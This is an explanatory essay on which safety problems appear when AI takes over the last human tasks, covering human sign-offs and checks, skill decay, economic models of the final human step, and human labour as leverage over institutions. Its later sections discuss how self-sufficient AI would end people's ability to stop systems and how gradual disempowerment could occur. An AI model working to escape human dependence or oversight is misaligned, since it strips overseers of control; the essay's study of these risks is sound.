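# Which safety problems appear only when AI takes over the last human tasks

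## What the last human tasks are and how they can contribute to safety

Automation rarely removes people from a process all at once. Machines and software take over most of the work, and people keep a few jobs, such as approving decisions, freeing jammed machines or checking finished products. A *residual task* is a job that people still do in an otherwise automated process. As artificial intelligence (AI) improves, machines become able to do these tasks too, which gives employers a reason to hand them over.

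Organisations, regulators and the public often rely on the person doing the residual task to catch mistakes, or to stop the process when something goes wrong. Removing that person may reduce *safety capacity*, the ability of a process and the people around it to prevent, notice, stop or repair harm. The size of the reduction depends on what the person was contributing. Losing a clerk who reads every file would reduce safety capacity much more than losing one in the same post who clicks "approve" without looking.

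### Three kinds of residual task

A *sign-off* is a person's formal approval that a process needs before it can continue. For example, a manager may approve a payment that accounting software has prepared. People also sign off on actions by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps with little instruction. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of repeating work cycles that people set up for coding agents and found that 36% include human approval, mostly before actions that are destructive, affect live systems, move money or reach outside parties.

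Physical operation covers the handling that a machine cannot yet do itself. In *Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations* (2026), an interviewee described an automated wheelchair that 26 employees had learned to use and to reset when it malfunctioned. The people introducing such equipment expected to replace the staff who monitored the trials, but some of them still relied on staff as a fallback.

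In a quality check, a person examines the output for faults. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the example of breast cancer screening, where an AI system marks likely abnormalities on an X-ray image and a radiologist reviews the image and the patient's history before deciding on further tests.

One job can combine these kinds of task, but a person may sign off on work without checking it, or check it without having the power to delay anything. Designers don't usually choose which tasks to leave to humans based on their value to safety. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that operators inherit whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which can be "an arbitrary collection of tasks".

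### In, on and out of the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" draws on engineering control loops. In a machine that a person supervises remotely, for example, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine, and the person can be part of that circuit. Writers later extended the phrase to decisions in fields such as health care and finance, where no such circuit exists, as Wilson, Swana and colleagues point out in *Humanwashing* (2026).

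Baum and Laux use a causal test to distinguish a person *in the loop* from a person *on the loop*. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but they can prevent, change or override them. Someone whose sign-off is mandatory is therefore in the loop, even if approval has become routine, while someone who only has a short window to veto a decision is on the loop.

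A system is *out of the loop* of human control when it runs without direct human input or intervention. Sources differ on whether this includes systems that people review only afterwards. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes, defends and attacks software, places a person who receives a summary afterwards out of the loop. Baum and Laux would count someone who reviews the logs every week as on the loop, because the review can change later decisions. A weekly review comes too late to prevent irreversible harm.

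A person in the loop may still have little influence. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify arrangements by how far a person's answers can alter the result. In their example of a route planner, a driver who can only accept or reject one route is doing "trivial monitoring". If the planner offers several routes, the driver makes one real choice at the end. If driver and planner settle the destination, stops and priorities together, the driver shapes the result throughout. So a yes-or-no sign-off counts as in the loop under the first scheme but as trivial monitoring under this one. The two schemes measure different things, and both matter because a person who can only accept or reject has little influence over what the machine proposes but can still block it.

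### Presence and function

Regulators have started to insist on the distinction between a person's presence in a process and their function, which is the difference they make to what happens. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a human does not in itself produce better outcomes. AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority, cites EU guidance under which a decision still counts as fully automated if someone routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to mean advertising a human in the loop without showing what that human does.

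A function may also survive when the person who performed it is removed. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) argues this for the reviews that companies hold before they buy or release software. It proposes that a machine can take over a review if it has access to the necessary facts, its decisions meet the required standard and it has valid authority to make them. In a test on 300 synthetic projects, the best of three AI models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, completed 95% of individual reviews and 77% of whole review sequences correctly. An ordinary rule-following program completed every review correctly, because the test supplied the rules and the relevant facts in structured form. The experiment therefore supports replacing a person who applies known rules to known facts, but it does not show what happens when nobody thought to include an important fact.

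### Seven functions a person may serve

Lawmakers rarely state what they want the human in the loop to do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, identified nine possible roles, some of which serve aims other than safety, such as protecting jobs or respecting the dignity of the people affected. Their list and the engineering literature together suggest seven functions that bear on safety.

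The most familiar of these tasks is *detecting errors independently*. A check is independent if its mistakes do not correlate strongly with those in the work it examines. In Michigan, a computer system accused people of unemployment fraud, and a later audit found that 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong. Crootof and colleagues report that the figure was 44% where a human reviewer took part. That is still a high rate, and the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that reviewers caught many errors. Independence depends on how a person reaches a judgement. Baum and Laux contrast a radiologist, who can read the image unaided, with a surgeon who sees internal structures through a digital overlay and so depends partly on the machine for the evidence. Even the radiologist may be subject to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's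 output, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking.

People can also *stay skilled enough to take over* when the machine fails. Written instructions and someone on call are not enough. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which someone called in during an emergency has no time to do.

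A human step also *limits pace*. Crootof and colleagues mention requiring human approval of individual trades as a way to restrain high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell faster than people can follow. The delay gives others time to see a fault before it spreads, but it also gives the organisation a motive to remove the step. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts that once software can repair a security flaw in seconds, companies will treat human approval as a *bottleneck*, a step that limits the whole process.

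Human workers also *notice things outside their job description*. Someone hired to load a machine may smell smoke, for example. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether AI models do something similar, using 64 written radiology cases that each combined a lung nodule with a second, life-threatening finding. When told to report all significant findings, the models mentioned the second one almost every time. When told to evaluate the nodule in detail, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, mentioned it in 8% of cases. Other models did much better, and in a separate set of 24 scenarios, a second AI system with an open-ended brief filled in every omission. People don't reliably notice such things either. In an earlier experiment that Shin describes, 83% of radiologists looking for nodules failed to report a gorilla that researchers had inserted into the scan. Noticing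 the unexpected seems to depend heavily on whether a person or an AI has the task of looking widely.

*Refusing* means declining to carry out or approve something. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching the process to manual. The anecdote shows that people at the controls can defy both a system and their employer, though not that these operators ran the plant more safely. Refusing requires authority and some courage, and EDPS notes that operators may hold back for fear that the machine will prove right.

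*Carrying responsibility* can improve safety if a person who expects to answer for harm takes more care to prevent it. It can also reduce safety if a firm can pass blame to an operator, because the firm then has less reason to repair its system. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The driver had looked down about 6 seconds before impact, and the system gave its first warning 0.2 seconds before impact. According to Chiodo and colleagues, criminal and civil liability fell on the driver and not on the company.

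The last function, *keeping the machine dependent on people*, is not among the nine roles. Bainbridge quotes an earlier observation that even highly automated electric power networks need people for supervision, maintenance, expansion and improvement. As long as this is true, people can stop a system by withdrawing their labour, even if they have no stop button. The dependence would end with *self-sufficient AI*, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and expand themselves without human labour.

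### Bainbridge's ironies and their limit

Bainbridge wrote about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft. In her account, designers regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove him. The first irony is that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. The second is that designers still leave the operator the tasks they cannot automate, typically watching the system and taking over when it fails.

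Automation makes both of those tasks harder. Skills decay without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. Yet manual control is most likely to be needed when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than average. Monitoring is also hard, because even a motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. And if the company installed the computer because it decides better and faster than the operator, the operator cannot check in real time that its decisions are right. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

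In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to AI agents. They add that users stop paying close attention to approval requests when the requests are constant.

All of this assumes there is an operator. Friedrichsen's *AI and the ironies of automation* states explicitly that the observations apply to processes that are less than 100% automated. Bainbridge expected humans to stay substantially involved, partly because automating some operations would cost more than the product justified and partly because the public would reject dangerous systems with no human component. Full automation would end several of her problems, since nobody would have to monitor a quiet screen all night or regain control in seconds. But the first irony would remain and could become more serious, because designers would still make errors and no operator would be there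 to compensate for them.

### Threshold and gradual problems

A *gradual problem* grows as automation increases, while people are still involved. Skill loss is a likely example. A *threshold problem* is absent or small while one human step remains, and appears when that step is automated. The pace of work can be a threshold problem. Suppose a process has ten steps and a person does the last one, handling 200 cases a day. Even if the other nine steps are automated, output can't exceed 200 cases a day until the last one is automated too.

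A person can still be involved in a process after the critical human step is gone. On a widely used scale of automation, one level has the computer act if a human approves, and the next has it act unless a human vetoes in time. On the scale, this is one more increment, but Baum and Laux see a change of kind, because the process no longer needs a human to act before it continues.

*When Not to Automate* (2026) proposes a warning rule that combines both ideas. The rule gives a warning when automated subtasks reach 80% of the working time of the whole process and regulation requires none of the remaining human steps. The share captures gradual erosion, including the decay of manual fallbacks that no single decision to automate would reveal. The exception for a legally required step is more doubtful, because it treats the step as a point of recovery even if the person there approves everything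 without reading it.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a company uses an AI system that makes 10 errors in every 1,000 decisions. A human reviewer catches 6 of them, so 4 get through. The company then considers three changes.

| Arrangement | Errors caught per 1,000 decisions | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | 6 | 4 |
| No reviewer | 0 | 10 |
| Machine checker with different blind spots | 8 | 2 |
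| Machine checker with the same blind spots | 1 | 9 |

Removing the reviewer without a replacement raises the number of errors that get through from 4 to 10. Replacing the reviewer with a machine whose blind spots differ from the first system's lowers the number from 4 to 2, but the reviewer might have caught both of those errors. If they are the costliest ones, the company may be worse off even though fewer errors get through.

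In the last case, the second machine tends to miss the first one's errors, as can happen when two systems learn from similar data. It catches 1 of the 10 errors. The company might not find this out beforehand, because the same machine could catch 8 of 10 errors that testers planted if they chose kinds it can detect.

The timing of the loss depends on how many errors the reviewer still catches before being removed. If the reviewer still catches 6 of 10 errors on the final day, the loss happens at removal. If years of routine have already reduced that number from 6 to 1, then 9 errors were getting through before the removal, which adds only one more.

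The table also counts errors per decision, so it doesn't show the effect of pace. Suppose the reviewer could handle 1,000 decisions a day and the better machine allows 10,000. Uncaught errors then rise from 4 a day to 20, even though the rate per decision halves.

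## Economic models of the last human task and of checking skill

Few organisations have removed the last person from a process, so economists have mostly studied that step with models. A model can show, for example, that under certain assumptions a firm trying to cut costs will drop a particular check. It can't show how often real firms do so or how much harm results. Three of these models cover output, costs and wages in production that depends on many linked tasks. They leave out accidents and undetected errors, so anything they suggest about safety is an inference. A fourth model deals directly with people's ability to find errors.

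### Attention to the last task

The economist Michael Kremer used the term "O-ring" for production in which one badly done step can ruin the whole product, after the faulty rubber seal that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies his idea to a worker whose job consists of several tasks. The qualities of the tasks multiply, so doing one task half as well halves the value of the worker's whole output. The worker's time is fixed, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed hours on the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

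*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, sets out the algebra. A worker with *h* hours and *n* tasks spends *h/n* hours on each and reaches a quality of *a* × *h/n*, where *a* is the worker's productivity. Suppose machines of quality *θ* take over *k* of the tasks. Each remaining task then gets *h*/(*n* − *k*) hours, and output becomes

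θ^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a worker has 40 hours a week for five tasks. The last column of the table gives the quality a machine would need to take over one more task without lowering output, where 1 is the quality the worker reaches in 8 hours.

| Tasks the worker still does | Hours on each task | Quality a machine needs to take over one more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.53 |
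| 3 | 13.3 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 40 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | |

The first machine can be much worse than the worker at its task, because the worker can then spend 10 hours instead of 8 on each of the other four tasks, and those four improvements of 25% multiply to more than double the output. The last machine replaces someone who is spending the whole week on one task, so it has to be five times as good as the worker was at the start. The worker therefore gives the last task the most attention just before the machine takes it over. If that task is a safety check, the process loses its most careful checking in a single step, which would be a threshold problem.

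A firm may not wait for a machine that good, because removing the last task also saves the worker's wage. The essay on Imas's newsletter gives the example of a $10 million investment that automates one task. The firm has much more reason to invest if that is the worker's only remaining task, because it then saves the whole wage, whereas it would still have to employ someone if 19 other tasks remained. A reader commenting on the essay predicts that such jobs will become more and more valuable and then disappear overnight. In a related result, Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may have to automate several tasks together, so jobs may change in jumps even when machines improve smoothly.

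The peak in attention occurs only if the firm neither cuts nor reassigns the hours that automation frees. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that if AI automates 90% of a job then everyone does the other 10%. For lawyers, that could mean more time for strategy, but it could also mean less work and fewer lawyers. In the example above, the firm could give the worker the last task from five separate processes. Each task would get 8 hours, as before, so there would be no peak in attention.

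More hours may not mean better checking. The model assumes that quality rises in proportion to time, which doesn't fit the passive monitoring that Bainbridge described. Someone who investigates difficult cases may use 40 hours well, but someone who waits for a rare alarm probably won't. Firms can also redesign the job. Gans describes a hospital where AI starts to read images and the radiologist's remaining work either becomes one broad role or is split between a clinician who advises other doctors and a specialist who monitors the AI. If the work is split, the person with the most medical knowledge may no longer monitor the AI. The argument for a threshold problem is most convincing where the last task requires active judgement and the firm still assigns a skilled person's time to it.

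### The last human step as a limit on pace

The last human step can also be a bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a set of essential tasks and call the scarcest ones weak links. Their basic formula is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here *Y* is total output and *Yᵢ* is the amount of task *i* that gets done. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If *σ* is below 1 and every task but one is done in unlimited amounts, total output equals the amount of that one task. Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.3, based on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. They also note that computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. This is what one would expect if tasks that computers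 can't do limit the gains from cheap computing.

In an invented example, a machine takes 1 hour to prepare a case and a person takes 9 hours to review it, so each case takes 10 hours. These figures match the formula with *σ* at 0.5, where the two times are added together. The firm can buy a machine that is 100 times faster, remove the review, or do both.

| Arrangement | Hours per case | Cases in a 40-hour week |
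|---|---|---|
| Original machine with review | 10 | 4 |
| Faster machine with review | 9.01 | 4.4 |
| Original machine, no review | 1 | 40 |
| Faster machine, no review | 0.01 | 4,000 |

Making the machine 100 times faster barely changes the total time while the review remains. Removing the review then cuts the time from 9.01 hours to 0.01, or 36 seconds. If 1 case in 100 has a serious fault and the reviewer catches none of them, the process releases a faulty case about once every 23 weeks with the review and 40 a week without it. Even a reviewer who catches nothing therefore limits the damage by slowing the process, and this protection disappears all at once when the review is removed. The pressure to remove the reviewer builds gradually, though, because each improvement in the machine increases the speedup from dropping the review. Dropping it makes the original process 10 times faster,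 but makes the process with the better machine about 900 times faster.

Jones and Tonetti find a similar jump for whole economies. If AI did a third of the economy's work with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than a fifth. If people always had to do 5% of tasks, automating the rest would raise output by a factor of about 3.6 at their value of *σ*. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%, and would explode only if those tasks were automated too.

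They simulate two futures. If machines improve as fast as they have across private business since 1950, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people keep some essential task. Infinite income is impossible, so this endpoint should not be taken literally. In the slower future, an economy heading for full automation looks the same for the next 75 years as one in which people keep 3% of tasks forever, so a long record of smooth growth would not reveal that a jump was coming.

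Other economists and commentators dispute how much weak links limit growth. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario that Jones considers, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones allows for. Jones and Tonetti also keep the set of tasks fixed and treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. A firm might instead redesign its process so that it no longer needs a slow step, such as review, even if no machine has learned to do that step.

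People also have to be able to move to the tasks that remain. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on the whole economy, offers two extreme assumptions about this. By default, all human labour moves freely to whatever tasks machines can't yet do. If people move slowly, the remaining tasks limit growth more. Free movement seems unlikely for expert checking, since someone who used to process invoices can't quickly learn to read X-rays.

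Automating the last tasks may also take a long time. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), even an economy that eventually automates everything does so slowly at the end, with people's share of tasks shrinking according to a power law. Under the simplest such law, a share that falls from 10% in year 10 to 5% in year 20 doesn't reach 2.5% until year 40. The decline across the economy can be this slow even if individual firms drop their last human step suddenly, because different firms can do so at different times.

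Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harms, because damage to one link can severely harm the whole chain. Jones has deliberate misuse in mind, but an ordinary fault in an essential step could do the same. A human reviewer can therefore slow production while also keeping a fault from spreading.

### Chains of AI steps with no one in between

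People can also drop out of the middle of a process while someone still checks the end. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm whose product requires a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or let AI do it and check the result. The firm can also give AI several neighbouring steps as a chain, in which a person checks only the final output. In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a business question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps and the data scientist checks only the draft, nobody has checked the data or the analysis separately.

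The worker rejects a failed result and AI starts the whole chain again, so the expected human time is

time for one check of the final output ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where each *q* is the probability that AI succeeds at one step. A longer chain fails more often, but each failure costs only one check. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected time if AI does this step alone |
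|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

Taken one at a time, the first two steps are cheaper by hand and the third is cheaper with AI, for a total cost of 25 + 6 + 4.4, or 35.4. Having AI do all three in a chain costs 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. The chain succeeds on only about one attempt in four, but it saves so much human time that the firm prefers it. The worker loses the second step even though AI fails at it 70% of the time. Demirer and colleagues prove that a worker can lose a step this way however large their advantage over AI at that step, if the neighbouring steps suit AI well enough.

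In the model, chaining takes time but never reduces accuracy, because the worker always recognises a failed result. Suppose instead that the worker mistakenly accepts one in ten failed results. About 1% of the accepted results are then wrong if AI does only the third step, but about 22% are wrong if it does all three, because many more failures reach the same check. This extension isn't part of the paper. A real firm would probably notice such a high error rate but might miss a lower one, particularly if a mistake in the data leaves no visible trace in the report.

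Chains also grow in jumps, so a small improvement in AI can end a human task that many earlier improvements didn't affect. In a simpler example with one hard and one easy step, Demirer and colleagues raise AI quality from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the firm doesn't use AI. From 0.5 to about 0.92, AI does the easy step and a person checks it. Above that, AI does both steps and the person checks once.

Data on actual AI use fit this account. Demirer and colleagues matched descriptions of work tasks with usage data from Anthropic's Economic Index and found that AI tends to do consecutive steps. Among similar steps, AI was more likely to do those next to steps it already did. The data do not show whether firms dropped a check as a result or whether more errors followed.

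Every chain in the model still ends with a human check, so the model never removes the last person. It describes a problem that grows in steps, as one person's approval covers more and more work that nobody has seen. The problem also affects skill, because Demirer and colleagues assume that a job pays for every skill it requires and that steps inside a chain require none. A firm therefore saves money when its workers no longer need to know how to do those steps, although someone may need that knowledge when the AI fails.

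### Why a better checker can leave people less able to check

*Verification capacity* is people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without their usual automated checker. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model how an organisation decides how much of this capacity to keep. Their example is a team that maintains an important software service and relies on an automated tool to check code changes. The tool works well, so people get less practice at checking unaided. Then the tool breaks down while the service still needs changes, and company policy is for experienced staff to review them instead.

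The model treats checking as a matter of combining evidence. Total evidence *I* has three parts:

I = I₀ + N × K + G

*I₀* is what people without special training can see. *K* is the skill of trained people, which they apply over *N* inspection steps. *G* is what the automated checker adds, and in the illustration it falls to zero in an outage. The probability of detecting an error is then

detection = Φ(b₀ × √I − a)

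where *b₀* is the size of the error and *Φ* is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a score into a probability. The number *a* depends on how many false alarms the organisation accepts. It is 1.645 if people may wrongly flag 5% of sound work. Without such a limit, a reviewer could detect every error by rejecting everything.

With the numbers that Gan and Gan chose, *b₀* × √*I* equals the square root of the sum of 0.25, human skill and the checker's contribution. If skill is 0.48 and the checker contributes 16, the sum is 16.73 and its square root is 4.09, which gives a detection rate of 99.3%. Without the checker, the sum is 0.73, its square root is 0.85, and the detection rate drops to 21.5%.

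Extra evidence usually helps less when there is already a lot of it. A team with a skill of 2.46 detects 50% of errors unaided, and one more unit of skill raises that to 61%. With a weak checker that contributes 2.25, the same unit raises detection from 72% to 79%. With a strong checker that contributes 16, it raises detection only from 99.6% to 99.7%. So the better the checker, the less the organisation gains from skilled people while the checker is working, and the less it chooses to spend on keeping them skilled. Formally, the mixed second derivative of the miss rate with respect to skill and checker quality is positive. This result depends on people improving detection while the checker works. In models where human skill matters only after the AI fails, a checker that detects more errors while working would not by itself make skill less valuable.

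Skill also fades, by 15% each period in the illustration, and the organisation can replace it through training or by keeping some routine work for people to practise on. Practice costs money because a machine could do that work faster. The organisation minimises the total cost of maintaining skill and of undetected errors. Gan and Gan assume that it foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from errors itself, so the result doesn't depend on negligence or on pushing costs onto others. They compare three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker, each after a long period without outages.

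| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while the checker works | Detection when an outage starts | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| More informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker detects the most errors on ordinary days and the fewest when an outage starts. It begins retraining at once, and after ten periods it is only about 6 points behind the organisation with the weakest checker. If 20% of periods are outages, it misses 8.8% of errors over the long run, against 15.0% with the weakest checker. However, its misses are concentrated in the outages, when it misses 41.3% of errors against 23.0%. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether errors do more damage during an outage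 than at other times. All these figures come from a simulation with invented parameters, so they show that the effect is possible, but not how large it is in a real organisation. Observational data from colonoscopy and from airline pilots also show weaker unaided performance where automation is routine.

In the model, reviewers lose skill gradually, and the loss stays hidden until an outage. People without task-specific training would detect 12.6% of errors unaided. If the organisation with the weakest checker dismissed its skilled reviewers just before an outage, detection during the outage would fall from 75.0% to 12.6%. In the organisation with the best checker, detection would fall only from 21.5% to 12.6%, because the reviewers had already lost most of their skill while employed. Nobody would notice this loss in daily results, since losing all the remaining skill lowers detection only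 from 99.3% to about 99.1% while the best checker works.

The model may understate what the last person contributes, because it assumes that the cost of training doesn't depend on how much skill the organisation still has. The organisation can therefore rebuild from nothing as easily as from a small team. In practice, experienced staff often train new staff and judge whether they are ready. If the last expert has left, retraining could take much longer, which would be a threshold problem that the model doesn't include.

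### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation may require people to always be able to detect a certain share of errors, however rare outages are. They then need enough skill on the first day of an outage to last until help arrives. Gan and Gan work through a case in which people need a skill level of 1, lose 10% of their skill each period, and get no benefit from training that starts when the outage begins until four periods later.

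If the organisation starts with a skill of exactly 1, it meets the standard for the first decision only. Its skill then falls to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. To meet the standard at the fourth decision, the last one before the new training takes effect, the starting skill *K* must satisfy

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × K ≥ 1

so *K* must be at least 1 ÷ 0.729, or 1.372. The organisation needs about 37% more skill than the standard itself requires. In general, the reserve is the required skill divided by the survival rate raised to the power *L* − 1, where *L* is the number of periods before new training helps. It grows quickly with the delay. If training took eight periods, the reserve would be 2.09. Staff turnover has a similar effect, since a loss of 20% a period over the original four periods would raise it to 1.95.

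Training already under way reduces the reserve an organisation needs. If a group finishing next period will add 0.2, the organisation needs only about 1.15 at the start. A promise to begin training once the checker fails doesn't reduce the reserve needed, because that training can't improve decisions made before it takes effect.

According to the detection formula, people need a skill of 8.31 to detect 90% of errors with 5% false alarms and no checker. The organisation with the intermediate checker has a skill of 2.46, less than a third of that. A higher standard adds more to the costs of organisations with better checkers, because they would otherwise keep less skill. A rule that people must always be able to detect half of all errors adds nothing to costs for the organisations with the two weaker checkers, but about 15% for the one with the best.

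The skill an organisation keeps also depends on its liability. If the organisation with the intermediate checker bears only 30% of the harm from its errors, it keeps a skill of 0.57 instead of 2.46 and detects 23% of errors at the start of an outage instead of 50%. Making it bear all of the harm would restore detection to 50% but not raise it to 90%, because even a fully liable organisation has no reason to meet a standard that costs more than the harm it prevents.

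The pattern of outages matters as well as their total length. Suppose a checker is down 20% of the time. If each period's outage is independent of the last, the organisation has the same reason to invest in skill at all times. If outages are rarer but longer, skill is worth less to it while the checker works and more once an outage has begun. In the illustration, a first unit of skill is worth 2.46 at all times when outages are independent. When they are rarer but longer, it is worth 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 during an outage. The organisation then has the most reason to train people once an outage has begun, which is too late to help with the first decisions. A supplier's promise of 80% availability is therefore a poor guide to how well prepared its customers are.

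An organisation can measure its skill by planting known errors in work it has already verified and asking people to find them without the checker. A test with only 100 faulty and 100 sound cases is precise enough to distinguish the intermediate organisation's skill from the level needed for 90% detection, but it can't reliably detect one period's decay. It also covers only the kinds of error that the testers thought to plant. Some regulators require practice as well as tests. In the United States, a licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence.

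### Limits of the model and alternatives to a human reserve

The model covers ordinary errors that arrive at the same rate whether or not the checker works. If a system change both disabled the checker and introduced new faults, errors would be more common during an outage, and an organisation that planned for equal rates would keep too little checking skill. The model also applies only to outages that people recognise. If the checker silently stops finding errors, the errors it misses cause harm before anyone turns to the reserve.

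Gan and Gan also assume that people and the checker provide independent evidence. If a reviewer and a tool rely on the same incorrect reference document, adding their evidence together overstates what they can detect. The model also leaves out automation bias, but it suggests a way to measure it by comparing how much the checker could add, based on its own score, with how much it adds when people use it. A shortfall could mean that people ignore good advice, defer too readily to bad advice or duplicate what the checker does. The test measures the combined effect of these problems without separating them.

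In some cases a better checker makes human skill more valuable. This can happen when the organisation tolerates false alarms on less than about 2.3% of sound work and detects less than half of the errors. The evidence is then too weak to justify flagging most errors, and a little more from either the checker or human skill can justify flagging many of them. With a 1% limit on false alarms, the effect appears where detection is between about 4% and 28%. Once the checker and untrained people together can detect at least half of the errors, further improvements to the checker again reduce the incentive to invest in skill. Some tools also produce results that only an expert can interpret, which the formula doesn't capture. One sign of this would be a checker that helps skilled people more than unskilled ones. Where simulations or exercises teach as well as routine work does, an organisation can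 automate the work and keep the skill.

A reserve of skilled people is only one way to get through an outage. A second automated checker could take over, if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. If the organisation with the best checker in the table had a backup as good as the weakest, it would detect about 53% of errors at the start of an outage instead of 21.5%. An organisation could also bring in outside experts, delay the decision or suspend the service. If it can stop safely, it may need no human reserve, but stopping is harder for a hospital or a power network than for a software update.

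A less drastic option is to accept more false alarms. If the organisation with the best checker lets people flag 20% of sound work during an outage instead of 5%, detection at the start rises from 21.5% to 50.6% without any extra skill. The 90% standard then requires a skill of 4.26 instead of 8.31. Among 1,000 changes with 10 errors, people would catch about 5 errors instead of 2, but would also hold up 198 sound changes instead of about 50. The organisation would have to examine those changes or leave them waiting, so it must be willing to slow down when it has already lost the tool that made it fast.

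## Arguments that institutions and AI systems are restrained by needing people

People have leverage over anyone who needs their work. Employees can strike, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and technicians can refuse to repair a power station. If this leverage restrains governments, companies or AI systems, then automating the work removes a safeguard, even when the machines do it perfectly.

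The three arguments that build on that idea concern the incentives of economies and states, the number of accomplices needed to seize power unlawfully, and the physical upkeep of AI. No society has ever run without human labour, so the evidence consists of historical comparisons, reasoning about incentives, and forecasts. This evidence can make it plausible that a restraint exists and show how it could disappear, but it can't show how strong the restraint is.

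### Economies and states that need workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways people keep institutions serving them. People exert explicit control when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They can exert implicit control without intending to, because economies and states can't function without human work and thought. An institution that ruins its people therefore eventually fails. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

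The economic argument is that firms compete to make what people want because people have wages to spend. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and by the paper's figures about 60% of output has gone to labour for over a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, most people lose their wages and much of their spending power, and firms have less reason to produce what those people need.

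States depend on their populations for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that this dependence pushed states towards more inclusive institutions. A state has a reason to fund schools if it needs skilled workers, and to extend political rights if it needs a motivated army. If a state could tax the profits of AI companies and police its streets with machines, it would have less reason to do either.

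This outcome can happen without anyone planning it. A company that keeps strict human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human administrators may fall behind a rival. People may also stop training for work they expect machines to take over, which makes them less useful before the machines arrive.

The closest real comparison is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. According to Kulveit and colleagues, citizens of such states take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the loyalty of elites and the army. This suggests that governments are less restrained when they need their people less, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because oil states differ from others in many ways. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Even the richest oil state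 needs human police officers and officials, so an automated state could become more independent of its people than any rentier state has been.

### Votes, law and ownership without labour

People who no longer work might keep control through elections, courts and shares in AI companies. Retired people in many democracies do little paid work but still receive pensions, partly because they vote. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who holds authority. People could therefore depend on machines without losing control of them.

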